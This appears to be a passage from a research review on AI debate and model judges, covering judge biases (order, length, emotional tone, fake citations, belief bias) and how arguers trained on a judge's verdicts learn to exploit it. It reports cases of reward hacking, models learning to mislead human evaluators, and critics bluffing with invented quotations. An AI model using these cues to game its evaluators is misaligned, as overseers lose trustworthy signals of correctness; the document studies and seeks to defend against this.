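Zahraei and colleagues separated belief from truth by inventing a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, while its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These are extreme examples, and the average shifts were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points. Because Anvik doesn't exist, the documents contained no facts about him, so the changes in scores must have come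 from the beliefs that training instilled.

People have a similar belief bias, as Irving and colleagues worried. Human raters gave the two bleach sentences equal scores, but this shows only that people can separate how persuasive something is from whether they agree with it when there is no argument to assess.

### When debaters argue against their own beliefs

Debaters can have prior beliefs too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models to answer 300 subjective questions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military might use for mass destruction. They asked each question five times, also paraphrased it, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, sometimes defending the position they had expressed and sometimes the opposite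 one.

All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the position they had expressed. Carro and colleagues define lying as defending something one believes to be false, so they see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions have no correct answers, so the result can't show that true positions are easier to defend.

The judge's own beliefs may also explain much of it. If the models have similar moral views, a debater defending its own position will usually be defending the judge's position too. On a given question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of debates, no matter which models were arguing. A judge picking at random would average about 60% on this measure, because one side usually gets more than half the votes by chance.

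Ratings of the individual arguments support the explanation that the judge was mostly choosing a position it agreed with. Carro and colleagues showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own position and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the model's position as clearer, more relevant and better supported, yet debaters won less often when they argued against their own position.

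### Position and speaking order

The order in which a judge reads two finished answers can affect its verdict. An experimenter can swap this order without changing the answers. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, order bias was large in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o but small in all five language-model judges from 2026. It also affected all eight typed decision models, although every judge was instructed to ignore the order.

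Position bias was still strong in Gemma and Llama, the small open models that judged the debates about unfamiliar technology, so developers who choose a small judge because it is cheap need to test for it.

Speaking order can also sway judges. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first debater's latest argument before replying and has the last word. In 2025, Carro and colleagues compared this format with simultaneous debate, which Khan and colleagues used. Each pair of models had 290 sequential debates, so an unbiased judge would pick the second speaker about 145 times. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more often than that. The exception was the pairing of the strongest debater, GPT-o3, with the weakest, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

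However, the two debaters also differed in how they got their positions. The first speaker chose which position to defend, and the second took the other. The researchers also told the first speaker that the judge held views opposed to its own, and in response it often chose the position it didn't believe in. (The actual judge had no such views and had instructions to be objective.) Since the models were less persuasive when they argued against their beliefs, some of the second speaker's advantage may have come from being left with the easier side.

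To measure the effect of order alone, an experimenter would have to have each position go first in some debates and last in others. These debates also had no human judges, so they don't show whether the last word has the same effect on people.

### Length

An experimenter can test for length bias by adding words to an answer without adding information. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer this way, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the better answer 72% of the time, down from 86%. The padding hardly affected the newer language-model judges.

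The 2026 judges were biased against long answers. When the better answer was padded, their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85%, so they sometimes rejected a clearer explanation because it was too long. CALM's original test pads only the worse answer, so a judge with this bias would pass it easily.

Some dislike of padding is reasonable, because padding makes an answer slower to read, but the judges had instructions not to let length affect their verdicts. People share the older preference for long answers, though less strongly than model judges, according to earlier research that Lukassen and colleagues cite.

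The length of the arguments can affect judges even when both sides write the same amount. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave a correct and an incorrect arguer the same word limit and raised it in steps from 30 to 300 words. Most judges made the fewest confident mistakes at 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers leave out too much detail and that longer ones give the incorrect side more room for rhetoric. The study used five small open models, and their results diverged beyond 120 words.

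### Confidence and emotional tone

Agarwal and Khanna mainly studied how confidently a judge accepts a false answer. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, another defended a false answer emotionally and without expressing doubt, and a third chose between them. One question asked which Spanish club, whose name begins with "Real", wears white and black and helped to found the national league. The correct answer is Real Unión, but the second copy insisted that it was Real Madrid, a much more famous club.

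The judge rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined this with the probability that the model assigned to its choice. They then gave more weight to verdicts that the judge was sure about:

$$\text{confidence-weighted override rate}=\frac{\text{total confidence in wrong verdicts}}{\text{total confidence in all verdicts}}$$

Suppose a judge gets three verdicts wrong with a confidence of 0.9 and seven right with a confidence of 0.6. Its plain error rate is 30%, but its error rate weighted by confidence is $2.7/6.9$, or about 39%. A judge that was more confident when right than when wrong would have a weighted rate below its plain error rate.

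The judges usually stated lower confidence when they were wrong, but Phi-4, one of the largest models tested at 14 billion parameters, remained fairly confident in its mistakes. Most of the models also had a higher weighted rate on the benchmark's ordinary questions than on those designed to trip models up.

None of this shows how much an arguer's confidence influences a judge. The false side was always confident and emotional, and the true side was always neutral, so correctness, confidence and emotion changed together. Separating confidence from the other two would require confident and hesitant versions of each argument, with the rest of the wording unchanged.

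Lukassen and colleagues came closer to isolating emotional tone by rewriting either answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When they rewrote the better answer, accuracy fell from 99% to 42% for the typical typed decision model and from 97% to 30% for the median 2026 language-model judge. An angry tone changed 80% of that judge's verdicts, and a cheerful tone changed 44%. Rewriting the worse answer had almost no effect, because the judges were already rejecting it.

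Current judges therefore seem to penalize emotional language, at least in answers to mathematics and science questions. Part of the effect may instead come from a loss of clarity. The two answers in this test differed mainly in how clear they were, and an emotional rewrite can make an explanation less clear. If it did, the change in verdict may have been justified.

### Authority and the majority

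To test whether references impress judges, Lukassen and colleagues had a model invent books, web addresses and quotations, and added them to otherwise unchanged answers. For a question about the last step in a young bird's development, they added a remark about leaving the nest, falsely attributed to Nelson Mandela.

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it had an invented citation. The 2026 language-model judges chose such answers less often. Their median accuracy was 67% without citations, 89% when the worse answer had one, and 31% when the better answer had one. Because these judges avoided the answer with the citation, a test that added citations only to worse answers would wrongly suggest that citations made them more accurate in general.

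Rejecting a made-up quotation may be good judgement. The experiment can't show whether judges also penalise real references, because all the references were invented and some were absurd. A 2024 comparison cited by Lukassen and colleagues found that fake references influenced both people and models.

Claims about what other people think had less effect on the newer language models. The test added a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question", always in favour of the worse answer. None of the 2026 language-model judges met the researchers' threshold for bias on this test, but five of the eight typed decision models did. Two of those five, both modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, had excesses of 26 and 27 per 100 verdicts, compared with 6 for Qwen itself. Turning a language model into a decision model can therefore introduce a bias that the original hardly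 had.

A judge can defer to authority even after checking the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with software tools assessed whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99. When the prompt also contained a false warning attributed to an expert, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it. One example can't show how common this is.

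### A plausible explanation

An ordinary explanation can also mislead a judge. As the first section described, the 14 model judges in Cai and colleagues' study accepted more correct and more incorrect answers to questions about images when the answers came with explanations. The image, question and answer were the same with and without the explanation, so only the explanation could have caused the change.

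One study measured how much different kinds of text reduced the rejection of incorrect answers. A plain justification of the answer reduced it by 12.7 percentage points, the step-by-step reasoning that a model had produced with the answer by 13.8, and an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques by 12.5. Deliberate persuasion was therefore no more effective than a plain justification.

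Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can separate two possible reasons for this. The judge may have become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or it may have become more willing to accept any answer. Let $R_I$ be the share of incorrect answers that a judge rejects and $R_C$ the share of correct ones it rejects, and let $z$ convert a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Then

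$$d'=z(R_I)-z(R_C),\qquad c=\tfrac12\left[z(R_I)+z(R_C)\right]$$

where $d'$ measures how well the judge distinguishes the two kinds of answer, and a lower $c$ means that it accepts more readily.

Without explanations, the judges rejected on average 42.4% of incorrect answers and 23.3% of correct ones ($d'$ = 0.54, $c$ = −0.46). Plain explanations lowered these rates to 29.7% and 12.6% ($d'$ = 0.61, $c$ = −0.84). With them, the judges were considerably more lenient but about as good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately, they also found a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear average change in $d'$.

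An explanation persuaded judges only if it supported the particular answer. Generic text that looked like an explanation made them very slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much stricter. Judges accepted even 36% to 39% of the incorrect answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was attached, compared with 10% when the text was generic.

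Three models rated how rhetorical each persuasion technique was, and the ratings had no correlation with how often the technique led judges to accept incorrect answers. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered the rate at which judges rejected incorrect answers by 15.2 percentage points when the writer could see the image, and packing the text with information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4 points.

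Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from being persuaded. On easy questions, which they answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive explanations reduced the share of incorrect answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. The effect also varied between models. It averaged about 20 percentage points in the open models and was smaller in four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more incorrect answers when they saw explanations.

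Cai and colleagues tried five changes to the instructions on ten of the judges. Telling the judge to decide conservatively worked best, with a relative increase of 25% in the number of incorrect answers it rejected. Asking it to answer the question itself before judging gave a relative increase of 13%. If the ten judges were typical of all 14, the better instruction would raise the rejection rate from about 30% to 37%, still below the 42% the judges reached without explanations.

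Neither instruction made the judges less likely to accept correct answers than they were without explanations. But the gains varied by model. Conservative instructions raised the rejection of incorrect answers by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B, so a developer would have to check each model separately.

One-sided cases can also mislead people. The consultancies about unfamiliar technology made them more confident but no more accurate. But the consultant was trying to persuade them, so the experiment doesn't show how a neutral explanation would have affected them.

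### Agreeing with people

Developers often test a model judge by comparing its ratings with those of people. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) does this with more than 600 debate speeches. The larger models came close to individual human ratings in some respects, but their overall pattern of judgement differed. Even perfect agreement with people wouldn't show that a model can detect the truth, because a speech for the wrong side can still be well organised and convincing.

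*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes a test with a similar limit. A model reads someone's opinion and a reply to it, then predicts whether the reply changed that person's mind. The prediction counts as correct if it matches what the person reported. If people accept 60% of the false arguments they read, a model that matches them perfectly will also accept 60%.

Human audiences don't reliably reward accuracy either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with language models. Additional training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' factual claims less accurate.

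Nobody argued against the model in those conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. Accuracy was also measured claim by claim, and a political position can be reasonable even when some claims made for it are false. Still, the methods that changed people's opinions more tended to produce less accurate claims.

### Which biases cancel out

Experimenters can swap the order in which a judge reads two arguments, as well as which debater defends which answer. Swapping the order puts each answer in each position equally often, so position bias doesn't favour either answer overall. Position can still bias individual verdicts, and the Gemma judge's average accuracy over both orders was no better than guessing.

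Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers preserves more information than counting its verdicts. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Counting verdicts produces a tie, while the average of 0.65 favours the correct answer. Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging this way with typed decision models removed the position bias and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points, but doubled the computation.

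In a sequential debate, each reply refers to what came before, so the researcher has to rerun the debate with the speakers in the opposite order instead of rearranging the text. Each speaker must keep the same position.

Having the debaters swap answers prevents a more skilful debater from always helping the same side, but it doesn't remove a judge's bias towards one of the answers. If a judge believes that one answer is true, that answer has an advantage in either order, whoever defends it. More debates on the same question won't remove this bias, because the judge will lean the same way each time. Over a large set of questions, the effect of the bias depends on how often the judge's beliefs are correct.

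The effect of length and tone on a judge's accuracy depends on whether they differ between correct and incorrect arguments. If both kinds are equally likely to be long, a judge's dislike of length adds errors without favouring either kind. But correct answers may need longer explanations, or false ones may need more emotional language, and then the bias favours one kind on average. A model judge's preference for its own writing has a similar effect when the two arguments come from different models. A word limit can equalise length, but tone is harder to equalise.

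Explanations make judges more lenient. This effect should mostly cancel out in a two-sided debate, because both answers come with an argument and the judge can accept only one. Nothing offsets it when a judge assesses a single answer, and in the previous section's puzzle experiments, even adding a critic only partly undid it in the Opus judge.

A cue is usually more likely to change a verdict when the judge is less confident in it. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A developer could send the uncertain cases to a second judge, but this works less well for emotional tone and for citations on the better answer, which changed even confident verdicts. The same cue may also affect the second judge. When a cue changed a typed decision model's verdict, it changed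 a 2026 language model's verdict on the same prompt 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first model's verdict had not changed.

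## What happens when arguers are trained to persuade

A judge's bias does limited harm if the arguments that trigger it appear only by chance. But training an arguer on the judge's verdicts makes it produce more of whatever the judge accepted, including the kinds of wrong answers the judge tends to accept. This is judge exploitation, which much of the literature calls judge hacking or reward hacking.

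In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question and a judge scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to give the answers that scored above the group's average. An answer's correctness affects training only through the judge's score. For example, a judge might accept 90% of correct answers, 90% of plausible errors and 10% of obvious errors.

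| Kind of answer | Judge accepts | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Plausible error | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| Obvious error | 10% | 60% | 10% |

The acceptance rate rises from 42% to 82%, although no more answers are correct. The judge treats each kind of answer exactly as it did before, but the false acceptance rate rises from 21% to 79%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.2 to about 1.1, which makes the judge's approval almost worthless as evidence that an answer is correct.

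The model could also earn more reward by getting more answers right, and it may do so on questions it can solve. On questions it can't solve, it can win only by making plausible errors. These may also be easier to learn than correct answers. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues cut their training data to a fifth. A model trained on true labels then did much better on the training problems than on new ones, but the difference was smaller for a model trained on a judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular questions.

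### Two early results

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that this can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate it, making its answers more convincing but no more correct.

Debate training gave a more encouraging result in the same year. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate stories that the judge couldn't read. The model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates. It then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of the same question, and training taught it to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. If $r_0$ and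 $r_1$ are the judge's expected final confidence after each speech, the target probability of preferring the first is

$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma(\gamma r_0-\gamma r_1)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\gamma$ sets how much a difference in confidence matters. A speech that does only slightly better therefore gets only a slight preference.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. Without that training, it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the wrong answer in half the cases.

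Training the debaters, which required no answer key, raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two cases side by side, written by consultants who hadn't seen each other's. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, which suggests that much of debate's advantage came from the judge seeing both sides and relatively little from rebuttal. Even then, accuracy didn't rise as the consultants became more persuasive.

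These debaters had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, so training could make the judge more accurate but couldn't teach the debaters to choose correct answers. Training may also have improved their choice of quotations, as in the earlier experiments that made debaters more persuasive without training. Researchers have to let a model choose what to defend to find out whether training on a judge's approval makes the model's own answers more accurate.

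### Training on a judge's approval without an opponent

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained versions of Qwen3, with up to 14 billion parameters, on their own verdicts. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, a model wrote four answers, judged them, and trained to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. Zhou then checked the answers against a key that the model never saw. In the main experiments, the models had to answer without reasoning first, which kept their accuracy low.

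Over two rounds of training, the 4-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and acceptance didn't become inflated, so the problem came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the false acceptance rate. The overall acceptance rate is then $p=at+(1-a)f$, so

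$$p-a=(1-a)f-a(1-t)\le 1-a$$

The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, because the worst a judge can do is accept all of them. This limit follows from arithmetic and holds for any judge, so although Zhou calls it falsifiable, a gap within it is no evidence for a theory of how judges fail. How close training brings the gap to the limit is more informative.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
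|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, similar maths with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

A judge is most likely to accept a wrong answer on tasks where the model often fails, because a model that is usually right presents few wrong answers to accept. Developers also have the most reason to train a model on the tasks where it often fails.

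The wrong solutions that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training, so padding doesn't explain why it accepted them. They looked orderly but had the wrong arithmetic. Other judges also accepted more wrong answers. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, whose members all had to agree, accepted 44% of wrong answers before training. After training, it accepted 55% in one run and 65% on average over three runs. When the panel's unanimous verdict was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose, from 41% to 73%.

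Exploitation isn't inevitable, though. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the false acceptance rate rose from 54% to 75–82% in three of five runs but didn't rise in the other two.

The most effective remedy was making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. A judge that was only told to recompute the solution accepted 72% of the wrong answers, while one that wrote down its answer first accepted 1.2%. If a judge reaches its answer independently and requires an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems, which was about 7%.

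This works because the judge could already solve the problems. Qwen3-4B got 93% of them right when it could reason, whereas the model it was judging had to answer without reasoning. When Zhou had judges select the best of 16 programs, committing to a solution first reduced the gap between approval and correctness from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Committing first is therefore least useful on problems the judge can't solve, which are the ones debate is meant for.

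### A separate judge that doesn't change

In Zhou's main experiments, each model judged itself. Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* used separate judges whose weights were frozen during training. Wang trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, again on GSM8K, and each judge had to answer "Yes" or "No" without reasoning. The results below are for the smaller model on 200 new problems after 150 training steps.

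| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The strongest Qwen judge, the 7B model, held up best, but even its approval became much weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it would initially accept 80% of correct answers. Before training, the 7B judge accepted 16% of wrong answers, so it was about 5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. Later in training, it accepted 47% of wrong answers. Even if it then accepted every correct answer, this likelihood ratio would be only 2.1. The 3B judge went from accepting 27% of wrong answers to accepting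 86%, so its ratio fell from 3.0 to at most 1.2.

Wang also trained both models on the true labels to see what the method could achieve with a perfect judge. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller model's rose by 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve under one. The training method alone doesn't explain the steep falls under the weakest judges, since the smaller model's accuracy stayed at about a third when it trained on true labels.

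With the 3B judge, the smaller model's accuracy on the training problems rose from 24% to 39% during the first 40 steps, but it got no better on new problems. The model samples its answers with some randomness during training, and tests of saved copies showed that it had mostly become more consistent in giving the answer it already favoured. A developer who checked a few training answers by hand could have mistaken this for learning.

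The two studies agree closely, but both used school arithmetic and models far smaller than the ones developers rely on. Wang's judges had no chance to check anything, and a judge that can reason before answering would probably catch many of these errors, including the wrong sum of 5, 8 and 28 described in the first section.

### Training a critic against the model

Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems. They trained a model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge that could reason before ruling. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level but quickly passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

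In the debate condition, a single model played both proposer and critic, and each training step updated it in both roles. The judge's votes determined both rewards, and the critic gained what the proposer lost. The model did not train on the correct answers in either role.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
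| True labels | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true labels, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. They acknowledge that the calculation treats several answers to one problem as independent. They also pooled four debate runs with different settings and compared them with three runs without a critic. The figure for true labels comes from one run.

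The larger difference between training with and without a critic appeared after accuracy peaked. Training without a critic eventually lowered both accuracy and the judge's Matthews correlation. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and many of the model's solutions contained text meant to influence the verdict instead of better mathematics. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters because a developer without labels can't tell when accuracy peaks and will probably train past that point.

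Debate took more training steps to reach that point. The researchers had to use a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer.

The researchers also tried to help the judge without adding an opponent. In one test, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. The model learned to exploit this judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In another test, the model had to present its solution in short numbered steps to make it easier to check, but its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

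### Incentives override instructions

The critic's default instructions described it as an honest broker that should confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Critics instructed to find the strongest evidence against a solution ended up behaving the same way.

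This limits what we can conclude from the programming and puzzle debates in Elasky and colleagues' study, where critics could agree with the proposer. Those critics followed their instructions, but nobody was training them. A developer who starts with an equally candid critic and rewards it for each rejection should expect it to become less candid.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a proposer that was told to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They consider this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one that was only following a prompt.

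### Why the critics needed word limits

The critic sees the solution before speaking, so it can tailor its objections, while the proposer has to write something that will withstand any objection. This advantage helps explain why the critic won almost every debate in the preliminary runs without a word limit. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy fell sharply in those runs.

If the judge rejects every solution, correct and incorrect ones earn the same reward, so the proposer can't learn from it. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit, though it could reason privately at any length. Training was stable at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

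Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's success to the judge's preference for longer text, while Lukassen and colleagues find that newer judges penalise padded answers. Both can be true, because a longer critique can contain more objections for a weak judge to check, whereas padding only repeats what is already in the answer.

A word limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle error. Some correct objections need more than 150 words, and the judge might accept a flawed solution because the critic had no room to show what was wrong. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

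Even within the limits, critics used emphatic language and called minor problems fatal. Kenton and colleagues argue that this is partly acceptable because a developer would deploy only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the best case available whether or not it is true. The comparison holds only if false objections to correct solutions succeed less often than real objections to incorrect ones, because otherwise the reward no longer favours being right.

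One experiment suggests that getting a judge to accept the truth is difficult in itself. Researchers froze the proposer and trained the critic with true labels, rewarding it either for classifying solutions correctly or for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

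### What a rebuttal adds

With the normal judge, letting the proposer answer the critic made no difference. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model exploited this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level that debate had reached with the normal judge.

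The transcripts look worse than the accuracy figures. Against the weakened judge, critics often bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics, but the replies were also emphatic and accusatory. The proposer's first answers improved even though the exchange that followed was dishonest.

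### Better answers from a worse judge

Another team also trained debaters on mathematics in 2026, and Kenton and colleagues contrast that team's results with their own. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, but so did exploitation of the judge. The critic learned to attack correct and incorrect solutions alike, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In debates with four speeches, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then condemned it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

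A proposer can improve under such a judge because training compares answers to the same problem, so correct answers only need to be rewarded more often than incorrect ones. Suppose half of the proposer's solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of the correct ones and 3% of the incorrect ones. The judge is right only 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance, but a correct solution is more than three times as likely as an incorrect one to earn a reward (a likelihood ratio of 3.3). A judge's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is in training.

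Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two experiments differed partly because the other team's model could already solve most of its problems. They think this is why that team artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). The other team also published only one run of each procedure, so we can't tell how much its results would vary between runs.

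### Selecting the best arguments instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and their results depend on many settings. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested debate by selecting among a model's arguments instead of changing its weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, for debates with a rebuttal, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model judged all the resulting debates. Each problem required more than 50,000 calls to Sonnet and cost about \$500, so the main experiments covered only 28 problems in programming, ARC puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

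The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each side drew several arguments at random and used the most persuasive one. If a solution has rank $k$ among $N$ (with $k=N$ the most persuasive), the probability of choosing it as the best of $n$ draws is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, and there is a 65% chance that the selected solution is one of the top five. Raising $n$ increases the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the procedure favours the top-ranked options. The researchers could adjust this pressure separately for the proposer and the critic. When both were selecting, the critic first chose among its critiques of each solution, and the proposer then favoured solutions that did well against the chosen critiques.

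Without a critic, stronger selection made the proposer's programs more convincing and less accurate, but on ARC puzzles it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy on programming problems and reduced exploitation on the proofs. Adding a rebuttal brought further gains on programming and ARC but lowered accuracy on the proofs. Letting Sonnet reason longer on its own did worse than debate on programming and ARC but better on the proofs.

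Critiques selected for being the most persuasive did about as well as ordinary ones written from a prompt, with no significant difference. If that held in training, developers could use ordinary critiques and avoid most of the problems caused by critics that learn to exploit the judge.

But when Kenton and colleagues tried critics that didn't train alongside the proposer, the results were similar to or worse than those with no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train too. Both findings are tentative, because Kenton and colleagues' runs were preliminary and Arcadia Alignment had too little data to rule out a modest benefit from better critics.

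Another difference between the methods could explain the disagreement. Selection can choose only among arguments the model already writes, and it starts afresh on each problem. A model in training can learn what works against a fixed critic on one problem and reuse it on thousands of others. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this kind of learning. An untrained critic may therefore be enough when the pressure to persuade is light, but fail when it is heavier.

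### Does a better judge help, or a smaller gap?

Kenton and colleagues write that exploitation gets worse "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", the policy being the model in training. If exploitation depends on the gap in ability between judge and arguer, even a good judge will fail once the arguer is far enough ahead. But it may depend mainly on the judge's own weaknesses, in which case improving the judge would help however able the arguer is. These explanations are hard to tell apart because changing the judge's ability usually changes the gap too, as it did when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge.

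Wang tried to separate them by combining different models and judges. The measure of exploitation was the share of initially rejected wrong answers that the judge later came to accept:

$$h=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}$$

where $f_0$ and $f$ are the false acceptance rates before and during training. For judging ability, Wang used the probability that a judge initially scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. The gap compared this with the model's accuracy, both on a log-odds scale.

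In one comparison, the smaller model trained with the 3B Qwen judge and the larger model with the 7B one. The 3B judge had the greater lead over its model, so if the gap were decisive, $h$ should have risen no faster with that judge. Instead, $h$ reached one half after about 26 steps with the 3B judge, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. Later in training, $h$ was 0.82 for the 3B judge and 0.41 for the 7B judge. Because 0.41 is just below one half, the difference in speed depends on the threshold chosen, but $h$ also reached 0.3 sooner with the 3B judge, after 17 steps instead of 45.

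Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, better judges ended up less deeply exploited, with a correlation of −0.69. Judge quality had a correlation of −0.30 with the gap, and the interval included zero. With so few combinations, Wang couldn't show that the two correlations really differed. A judge's size wasn't a reliable guide to its quality. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended with $h$ between 0.37 and 0.85.

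These results contradict Kenton and colleagues' claim less directly than they might seem to, because the claim is about weaker judges and all but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the model in training. The one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the model did, and the model learned to exploit it almost completely. The comparison judge did no better, so the result couldn't show whether the gap between judge and model had made things worse.

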